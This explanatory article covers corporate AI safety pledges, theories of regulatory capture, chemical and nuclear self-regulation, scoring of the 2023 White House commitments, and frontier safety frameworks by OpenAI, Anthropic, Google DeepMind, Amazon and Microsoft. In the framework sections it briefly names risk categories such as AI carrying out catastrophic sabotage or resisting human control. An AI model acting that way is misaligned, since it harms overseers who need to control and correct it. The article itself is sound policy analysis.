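# Corporate AI safety commitments and how cloud, chip and model companies shape safety standards

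## How chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers gain or lose from safety rules

Corporate AI safety commitments are promises that companies make about how they will build, test, sell and secure artificial intelligence. No law requires companies to make or keep most of them. Some are joint pledges to a government, such as those that leading developers made to the White House in 2023. Others are safety frameworks, in which a company states which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. The same companies also sit on the committees that write technical standards (detailed specifications that a law or contract may rely on), answer government consultations and lobby over the laws that will bind them.

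Supporters of letting companies help shape safety standards argue that companies know the technology best and can act before legislators do. Critics fear regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the industry instead of the public. Whether a company gains or loses from a rule depends largely on what it sells, since the same rule may shut one company out of a market and bring customers to another.

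### Three layers of one industry

Chipmakers, the largest of which is Nvidia, design and sell the processors that run AI models. Cloud providers, led by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, buy these processors in bulk, install them in data centres and rent out the computing power. Model developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, use that computing power to train models and then charge for access to them. Some developers also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

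Most of the big companies work in more than one of these businesses. Google designs its own chips, rents them to cloud customers and trains the Gemini models. Microsoft and Amazon are mainly cloud providers, but they also make chips and models and have invested in outside developers. Nvidia releases open-weight models and invests in companies that buy its chips.

A limit on sales, such as an export control, hurts chipmakers first, because they lose revenue on every blocked order. Cloud providers may gain until the limit extends to rentals, because foreign customers who cannot buy chips may rent them instead. Domestic model developers gain if the limit leaves their foreign competitors short of computing power.

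Compulsory testing before release falls almost entirely on the model developer. The tests cost money, but the delay probably hurts developers more, because a new model's lead over its rivals may last only months. Chipmakers and cloud providers would sell a little more computing power for the tests, but would lose some sales if developers trained fewer models. Testing is harder for open-weight developers because they cannot recall a model once they release it, so a useful test has to cover how other people might modify it.

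Cloud providers bear the burden of customer checks. A know-your-customer rule requires a seller to verify who its customers are and, in some versions, to report certain uses. A large provider already runs identity and fraud checks on its corporate accounts, while a small one may have to build them from scratch. Chipmakers would have to track their chips through distributors and resellers. A developer that sells access to a closed model can check its account holders but would lose some customers by doing so. The publisher of an open-weight model has no customer list to check.

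In an audit, an outside party checks whether a company meets stated criteria and issues a formal conclusion. The developer pays fees, commits staff time and exposes some trade secrets. A clean report can also win business, since it gives a customer such as a bank a reason to choose that developer's model over another. Cloud providers have undergone security audits for years and advertise the certificates. Audits would have little effect on a chipmaker unless they covered its supply chain.

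Liability, the duty to pay for harm, is a concern for whichever company the law treats as closest to the injury. Developers would prefer that to be the business deploying the model, and cloud providers and chipmakers can argue that they are too far removed from the harm. A rich company has more to lose in court, but a start-up with $50 million cannot pay out more than that, however great the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to be careful.

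When a company works across several of these businesses, the same safety rule can hurt one and help another. Strict customer checks would burden Google's cloud business but might also keep computing power from competitors of its model business. Limits on selling chips abroad hurt Nvidia more than they hurt a company that mostly uses its own chips at home.

### Why an industry might want rules

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule obtain regulation for themselves and that it is "designed and operated primarily" for their benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state's power to compel: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that suppress substitutes or encourage complements, and fixed prices. He argued that cash is often the least attractive because new firms will claim a share of it,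 and that this was why American oil refiners preferred import quotas to a subsidy. The quotas cost the public $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. As an example of control over entry, he cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

The article also contains a statistical test. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where farms owned more trucks, the average rail haul was long (so trucks threatened the railways less) and the roads were better. These three factors account for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks, where the effect of road quality is too weak to distinguish from chance.

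Stigler observed that butter producers want less margarine, which is a substitute for butter, and more bread, which is a complement. The same reasoning applies to the AI industry. A chipmaker gains from almost anything that increases the number of models, including free ones, because every model needs chips. For a developer that charges for access, a free open-weight model of similar quality is a substitute for its product.

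Stigler's thesis has held up less well as a universal law. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, the online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, listed overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Stigler's own evidence includes an awkward case in which politics favoured small firms. The smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8%. *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, also points out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

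Later scholars gave the phrase a wider meaning. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 interview study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, counts a policy outcome as capture only if it is against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. Lobbying that weakens a law can therefore qualify as readily as lobbying for a licence that keeps newcomers out.

### Three routes from promise to rule

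A pledge can make a law seem unnecessary. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treat this as a kind of deterrence. Consumers who want a law have to organise and lobby for it, which takes money and effort. If companies restrain themselves somewhat, consumers have less to gain from a law and may not bother. In this theory, companies do restrain themselves, and data on toxic chemicals support that. Firms cut their releases as membership of conservation groups grew and, with it, the threat of regulation.

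The company's side of the calculation fits on one line. Let p0 be the chance of a law without the pledge, p1 the chance with it, L the cost of the law to the company and c the cost of the pledge. The pledge pays when

c < (p0 − p1) × L

Suppose the pledge lowers the chance of a law from 0.4 to 0.2, and the law would cost the company $1 billion. The pledge then saves an expected $200 million (0.2 × $1 billion), so it is worth making if it costs less than that. Even a pledge that eliminated any chance of the law would be worth at most p0 × L, the initial probability times the law's cost, which is $400 million here. The most a company should spend on pledges therefore falls as legislation becomes less likely, to $50 million at a 5% chance of a law. Companies can also free-ride on each other's pledges. If ten companies face the same law, all ten benefit from the lower risk regardless of who paid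 for the pledge, which may be one reason why governments and trade associations like to collect signatures jointly.

For a company that would profit from the law, L is negative and the inequality works in reverse. Innes and Sam (2008) list the hope of bringing on stricter standards that raise rivals' costs among the possible motives for voluntary pollution cuts. If the law were worth $100 million to a company and a pledge raised the law's chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.4, the company could justify spending up to $20 million on the pledge.

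That company hopes legislators will instead copy the pledge into law. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices written into the statute because they then avoid new compliance spending, while their competitors have to meet the same standard.

Such laws usually have sincere supporters as well. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by Yandle, uses the example of American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for them on moral grounds, bootleggers gained a day without lawful competition, and regulators were content because a blanket closing rule is easy to administer. Yandle, who began working for the government in 1976, found that industry representatives were sometimes afraid of losing costly rules. In AI policy, researchers who fear a catastrophe can fill the Baptists' role, and a developer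 whose competitors would struggle to comply can fill the bootleggers'. The theory explains why a law passes, but a law that passes this way may still be good. A Sunday closing law, for example, may reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers profit from it.

The remaining way for companies to shape safety rules is through standards. A statute may require only that a product be safe and leave the detail to a standards body. In the European Union, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, so the people on the committee that writes the standard decide much of what "safe" means in practice.

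Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain why a leading company would care. A price war loses the leader money now for an uncertain gain later, whereas a strategy that makes rivals' production dearer can pay at once, even if no rival leaves the market. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals and costs the leader next to nothing. In their model, one dominant firm faces a fringe of small ones. It chooses its output x and a strategy a, such as support for a costly standard, so as to maximise

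px − C(x, a), where x = D(p) − S(p, a)

Here p is the price, C the dominant firm's total cost, D the demand of the whole market and S the amount that the small firms supply. A costlier standard shrinks S, which leaves more demand for the dominant firm and lets the price rise. The strategy is sure to be profitable if, at the old level of output, the price rises by more than the dominant firm's average cost does. For example, if the standard adds $1 to the dominant firm's cost per unit and $5 to its rivals', and the price rises by $3, the dominant firm gains $2 a unit and its customers pay $3 more. Customers may still benefit overall if the standard makes the product worth more to them. Salop and Scheffman allow for this case, in which demand also rises and the gains have to be weighed against the losses.

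Many safety duties behave more like a fixed cost. Spending $20 million a year on compliance staff, tests and auditors would take 0.02% of revenue at a company with revenues of $100 billion, and 40% at one with $50 million. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the older theory dealt with variable costs. A fixed cost doesn't change the expense of serving one more customer, but it harms a small company by driving it out of the market or keeping it from starting. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a reassessment of Stigler in which the economist Sam Peltzman gives two examples of rules that weigh more heavily on small companies. Established firms can afford to prove that new drugs are safe and effective more easily than small innovators can, and the Dodd-Frank bank rules of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. Peltzman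 accepts that rules of this sort may do more good than harm.

The 40% figure is a poor guide to frontier AI, the handful of most capable models. An economist at a US think tank told Wei and colleagues that the worry about rules keeping newcomers out doesn't apply where a single training run can cost $1 billion. A sum of $20 million is 2% of that. The burden would fall instead on small companies that adapt or deploy models, unless the law exempted them. The example of Stigler's small refiners suggests that legislators may well exempt them.

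### What happened in chemicals and nuclear power

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Its American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities and left the results to each company, which had to work on reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Each member graded itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. No outsider had to verify it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

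In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested the programme using the emissions reports that US factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level predicted by its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected for their sector were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members. In some of the models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms and plants, and they do not insist that membership made things worse.

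Over the same years, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. King and Lenox even suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by turning public attention on the companies outside it. The codes also covered more than emissions, and the data leave out worker accidents. Still, the main result is hard to dismiss. Shared membership made good and bad companies look alike, and the members' common interest was in protecting their reputation, which an association can improve without reducing pollution. The industry later replied that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

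The nuclear industry is a more encouraging example. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to set standards for its members and assess their plants. Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* credits the institute with transforming nuclear safety. The book draws on well over one hundred interviews, which provide rich evidence, but all the operators belonged to the institute, so there is no control group of non-members.

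King and Lenox name several conditions in the same case that the chemical programme lacked. There were few nuclear operators, and government regulation limited competition between them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", also backed the institute. The institute twice passed its own assessment to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

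Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, but its developers compete hard for the same customers. King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs sanctions imposed by "informed outsiders", people independent enough to judge a company and able to find out what it does. Finding out what a company does is difficult. King and Lenox could do their own study only because US law had required individual factories to report their emissions for a decade, and AI has no comparable record.

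### How far companies shape AI policy

Wei and colleagues conducted their 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. They spoke to one serving and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six interviewees from US civil society and four from European and British organisations. They did not approach anyone then employed by a company that develops general-purpose models. This kept the companies' interests out of the answers but also excluded the people who do the lobbying.

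Interviewees named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Academic capture, where companies sway researchers through funding and access to computing power, came up in ten. Information management, such as withholding details of how a model was made, came up in nine. The status of technology executives and experts came up in seven, as did the media. The counts reflect what informed people considered important in early 2024, before any government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. They do not measure how often companies used each channel or whether it worked.

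Most interviewees did not regard US policy on general-purpose AI as captured, though many disliked how much influence the industry had. When they described what capture would look like, most feared weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using rules against competitors, although most commentators on AI use "capture" to mean large developers seeking strict regulation to shut out start-ups. The interviewees' examples were attempts to weaken rules, by widening the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act or raising the amount of computing power above which a model counts as advanced.

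*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a June 2026 paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, takes a much darker view and calls on policymakers and the public to treat capture as an emergency. It describes 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. These findings are good evidence that capture takes many forms. The paper does not present them as a measure of how far capture has gone, and they cannot serve as one because newspapers are more likely to report a lobbying scandal than an uneventful consultation.

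Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation in regulation both inevitable and desirable, because regulators need technical expertise and information about what happens inside the companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to those with expertise, which in AI means dominant companies with a stake in the outcome.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone allow companies to capture regulators through information. The study doesn't cover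 the private meetings and salon dinners that Wei's interviewees described, which leave no comparable record. The finding also suggests that companies' most useful contribution is information nobody else could cite, such as their training methods and records of failures, which they are slowest to disclose.

The other argument for voluntary commitments is that they can be made faster than laws. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The White House secured its first pledges from AI companies in July 2023, less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A company can rewrite its safety framework in a week if a new danger appears, though it can weaken the framework just as fast.

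*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and opposes a central government regulator. It argues that AI companies could capture such a body, even without corruption, and that entrenched groups whose incomes AI threatens, such as lawyers, universities and the healthcare industry, would also press the regulator to serve them. This is a fair warning against assuming that a public agency is neutral, but a much weaker argument for private bodies, which also depend on whoever funds them.

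### Five questions for every commitment

The theories and older cases suggest questions to ask about any pledge, code, standard or law that AI companies helped bring about. The same questions apply to Anthropic, which presents itself as cautious, and to Nvidia and Meta.

1. Who drafted the text? A company that writes the first version can write down what it already does.
2. Whom does it bind? A threshold or an exemption can take a company out of a rule as effectively as a vote against it.
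3. Who checks? Members of Responsible Care graded themselves, while the nuclear institute assessed its members' plants.
4. What follows a breach? The answer may be a fine, a blocked sale, bad publicity or nothing.
5. Who gains? That includes the public, if the commitment makes AI safer, as well as the layer of the industry that sells more or pays less because of it.

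## The 2023 White House commitments and how far companies kept them

On 21 July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test, secure and report on their most powerful AI models. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection (a start-up with a chatbot called Pi), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that these included most of the companies able to build a frontier model (CNAS, 2023). Eight more signed on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023): Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

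The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the original text. In it, companies commit to:

1. Test models through internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model or try to misuse it in order to find its weaknesses.
2. Work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) against hackers and disloyal staff.
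4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, through watermarks or records of origin.
6. Publish what their models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change.

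### What the wording left open

The archived documents do not identify who drafted the text. President Biden and Vice President Harris had met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and the administration consulted 20 foreign governments. At least one promise, to do red-teaming, required little that was new. The law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) that many AI companies already did it.

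The July promises about particular models applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". That excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2, which the public was already using, and any later model that only matched them. The second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compared each new model with the signatory's own best model. The change mattered for companies such as IBM and Nvidia, whose models trailed the leaders and might never have exceeded the industry frontier. Neither version covered a company's cheaper and weaker models, however many people used them. It is unclear whether the new scope replaced the old one for the first seven signatories.

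The September text added some qualifications. Companies now had to test for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and to share information in ways consistent with their contractual obligations. Because companies write many of their own contracts, the condition on sharing could let them withhold a good deal of information.

External testing meant "drawing on independent domain experts" for major releases. The commitments did not define "independent" or "major", or specify who would pay the experts or how much access they would get. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the research organisation GovAI, also noted that experts might test an early version that later training would change, and that nothing explained how their findings would affect the decision to release. A company could commission a thorough test, learn of a serious danger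 and still release the model without breaking the commitment.

The companies were making the commitments "immediately", but the text contained no deadlines, penalties or provision for anyone to check compliance. The watermarking promise covered only systems introduced after a company had developed its watermark, so it would never apply to a company that didn't finish one. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but it would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to "work toward" something.

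### How Wang and colleagues kept score

The fullest study of what the signatories did is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, two to seven per commitment, using wording from the pledge. With some help from an AI search tool, they looked for documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and they ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses. A company scored 1 on an item if its documents showed that it had met the item, and 0 otherwise. For items about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship.

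Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues call this agreement substantial, though two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. With 117 disputed scores, or about seven per company, a gap of one or two points between companies means little.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple lowest, with four (13.3%). The average was 53.3%, although the abstracts of the full paper and the shorter conference version give 52% and 54%. The 53.3% is somewhat inflated because eight companies received all four watermarking points for having flagship products that made no sound or images, and companies received a few other points by default. Excluding these 36 default points, the companies earned 220 of a possible 444, or 49.5%.

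Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The average score is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company that received full marks in the scoring table because it did not appear to develop frontier models. If Palantir scores zero, the average is 16.7%. The lower figure is the better one to quote because Palantir's full marks were not based on evidence that it protects weights. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did best, with two points out of three, and Amazon and Google got one each. Apart from Palantir, the other ten companies scored zero.

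The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for everyone else. Part of that gap comes from the rubric, which counted forum membership as the evidence for two of its 30 points. Those points account for at most 6.7 percentage points, so most of the gap must have another cause. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were closer to the commitments.

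### One item, scored step by step

Microsoft pledged a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" that draws on independent experts. To score this pledge, Wang and colleagues required a structured exercise devoted to external red-teaming, with a public account of what the outside testers did. The company also had to distinguish this work from its internal testing, and a standing reward scheme for reporting bugs did not count.

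The scorers treated Phi-4, a small model Microsoft built itself, as the company's flagship and did not count the OpenAI models it sells to cloud customers. They found a Microsoft document about building capacity for external red-teaming, but it did not make clear whether outside experts had ever tested Microsoft's models. They gave the item a 0, which lowered Microsoft's score by 3.3 percentage points. Microsoft may have hired outside testers without mentioning them. The text it signed in July 2023 applied to models more powerful than the industry frontier, so it may not have covered Phi-4.

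Nvidia got the same point for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in 2023. But the study scored Nvidia on Nemotron-4 340B, which came out in 2024, so the event cannot have tested that model. Amazon scored 0, and the scorers commented that they had found no relevant evidence. That comment is wrong, because elsewhere in the same table they note that Amazon reported using external red-teaming but gave no results. A bare mention would probably have failed the test anyway.

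### Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia

Added up by commitment, the points of the three large cloud providers and the chipmaker were as follows.

| Commitment (points available) | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (3) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Information sharing (4) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Security of model weights (3) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws (2) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
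| Watermarks and origin records (4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Public reporting (7) | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Research on societal risks (4) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Society's greatest challenges (3) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total (30)** | **20 (66.7%)** | **23 (76.7%)** | **22 (73.3%)** | **15 (50.0%)** |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to their models. None of the four got it. Selling software to federal agencies and testifying before the Senate did not count.

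Microsoft did best of the four on security and on rewards for reporting flaws. It lost points because the Phi-4 report had no tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers and no discussion of societal risks. Amazon published tests for these dangers but not its red-teaming results. Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority, in Google's case because the team reviewed products before launch.

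Google's single point for weight security is doubtful because it rests on a general statement that only staff with a business need have access. The rubric asked for controls specific to model weights, and Cohere received no points for a similar statement about its cloud infrastructure.

Anthropic's 24 points (80.0%) include four for watermarking that it received by default. Without them, it scored 20 of 26, or 77%. It earned full marks for red-teaming, information sharing, public reporting and rewards for reporting flaws, and it was the only company to show that it had a programme against insider threats. It did not show that it limited access to model weights to the staff who needed it, and it scored nothing on the commitment to help address society's greatest challenges. Wang and colleagues praise a web page on which Anthropic matches each of its commitments to what it has done. Because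 the study can count only what a company publishes, such a page makes points easier to find.

### What public documents cannot settle

Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. On the others, a company that kept its promise without publishing evidence scores the same as one that broke it. This matters most for model weights, because a detailed account of how they are protected could help a thief. The 17% measures what companies disclosed, and their actual security may have been much better. Still, at least one company had disclosed enough to earn each of the three security points, so the need for secrecy doesn't justify every missing disclosure.

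The method can also overstate how well a company kept its commitments. The researchers could not inspect what a company described, and they gave credit for helpful steps even where its other conduct undermined them. Meta got the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

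We also can't tell from the scores whether the pledge changed anything, because a company that scored 80% may have done the same things without signing. The AI search tool covered conduct from the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed. There was also no comparison group like the one in King and Lenox's study of the chemical industry, made up of similar companies that had not signed.

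For a 2024 article, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that the magazine found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on information sharing and outside reporting of flaws, which broadly agrees with their own results. Both assessments relied on what companies chose to disclose.

### Developers' promises and a chipmaker

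Nvidia could defend its 50% score by arguing that the commitments were meant for a different kind of business. The September text includes the line "different AI actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles", but it doesn't assign responsibilities to each role. Wang and colleagues criticise giving every company the same commitments and recommend separate ones for each layer of the supply chain. They cite a 2024 White House pledge against sexual deepfakes, under which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different platforms.

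The defence has some merit on weight security. The third commitment protects unreleased weights, and Nvidia published those of Nemotron-4 340B for anyone to download, so it had to guard them only until release. A zero for security therefore means less for Nvidia than for a company that keeps its best model secret, and the same goes for Meta and its Llama models. But if we leave out the three security points and the four watermarking points that Nvidia received by default, it has 11 of 23, or 48%. Making chips doesn't prevent a company from rewarding people who find flaws in its models or from telling other developers about new dangers.

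The larger mismatch is that the pledge omits the businesses through which these companies supply other AI developers. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, but the eight commitments don't cover who may buy them or how a seller should trace them. They also don't include checks by Amazon, Google or Microsoft on who rents their computing power. A company's score on the commitments therefore doesn't measure how it runs these businesses.

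### Did the pledges hold off a law?

On 30 October 2023, 101 days after the first seven companies signed the pledge, President Biden issued an executive order on AI. It required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 computing operations and to hand over the results of their red-team tests. Companies with very large computing clusters, including cloud providers, had to report those clusters too. The pledge had not named a government office to receive test results or given anyone the power to demand them. If companies make pledges to forestall legislation, the order looks at first like a failure for them.

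The July text called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the administration never presented them as a substitute for rules. By September, the White House was openly preparing the executive order. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected the pledges to support further regulation (*White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*). In 2024, the White House said the order had "built on" the commitments (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*). An administration has reason to describe its own policies as a coherent plan, but the timing does rule out the simplest version of the theory, that a pledge is enough to stop a government from regulating.

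The 2023 executive order on AI was not a statute, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Congress had passed no law to keep its reporting duties in force. The companies' pledges may have made legislation seem less urgent to some members, but a divided Congress, lobbying and real disagreement about the risks would also explain the inaction. To measure the pledges' effect, we would need to know how likely a law was without them, and we can't work that out from the sequence of events. Better evidence would be statements from members of Congress who had favoured a bill and then cited the pledges as a reason to wait.

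The revocation is even weaker evidence, because it followed a change of president. A new president can easily undo an executive order, and this one would probably have been revoked whether or not 16 companies had signed the commitments. The commitments remained in place, as Wang and colleagues note in the conference version of their paper. The companies had said they intended to honour them until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, but did not specify which country's or state's regulations would count.

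## Safety frameworks that companies write for themselves

Safety frameworks set out what a company must do once its tests find a dangerous capability, which the White House commitments left open. They usually set a threshold for each danger and specify the safeguards a model needs once it reaches that threshold. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and other developers followed, with encouragement from an industry association and an international summit.

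### The Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, five days after the first White House pledge. According to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023), the Forum's goals included promoting safety research, standards, independent evaluations and best practices. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Membership* page listed the same six companies in mid-2025 and did not include Nvidia. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and has a proven commitment to safety.

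The founders of the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropists started an AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million, and the fund began its first round of research grants in April 2024. In March 2025 the forum announced an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and a month later it introduced a series of technical reports on safety frameworks. The companies that must follow the frameworks are therefore also writing much of the guidance on them. They have relevant experience, since few outsiders have tested such models with internal access. But the forum has no penalty for a member that ignores its advice and, unlike the nuclear operators' institute, does not inspect its members.

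At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, as well as companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia, such as Mistral AI, G42 and China's Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page later added more signatories, including Nvidia, for a total of 20 by February 2025.

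Signatories promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. Total Telecom reported that they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks. This second promise is much stronger than anything in the White House text. However, each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk, so a company that sets them high enough may never have to hold back a model. The commitments also include no penalties.

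### From a dangerous capability to a decision

OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra in 2026 shows how a framework works in practice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous capabilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" could create new ways of causing severe harm, and needs safeguards during development.

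In August 2026 OpenAI judged that its model Astra, then unreleased, might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence and running more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received this rating.

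After Astra crossed the highest threshold, OpenAI added safeguards and released the model as GPT-6 Astra later that month. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, according to Nolan (2026). The threshold therefore placed a real burden on OpenAI, even though the company chose the tests, judged the results and decided when the safeguards were good enough. Under its framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides and a board committee oversees the process.

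The people who do this work matter as much as the procedure. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies less on fixed tests. The version effective from 8 July has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for AI that helps people with basic technical training make known types and one for AI that replaces the rare experts needed to design new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could carry out catastrophic sabotage. The fourth covers AI that automates research, especially AI research.

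A model meets the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Suppose the computing power developers use and the efficiency of their algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double speed, one year would bring two years of progress, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic would compare the new speed with the fastest sustained progress that people achieved without much help from AI.

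For each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely. It does not list the tests in advance because it expects any such list to go out of date. This worry is reasonable, but without a list, a breach is hard to prove. Anthropic also accepts that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the dangers. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, must also approve the report.

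### The other companies' frameworks

Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, automated AI research and, more tentatively, models that might resist human control. The September 2025 version of its framework requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before the public release of a model that reaches one of these levels. For some AI research capabilities, it also requires a safety case before large-scale use inside Google.

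Amazon and Microsoft both published frameworks in February 2025, in time for the deadline set in Seoul. They cover similar risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that does AI research or otherwise acts on its own. Microsoft grades risk as low, medium, high or critical and promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Amazon promises not to deploy a model that exceeds the framework's thresholds without appropriate safeguards.

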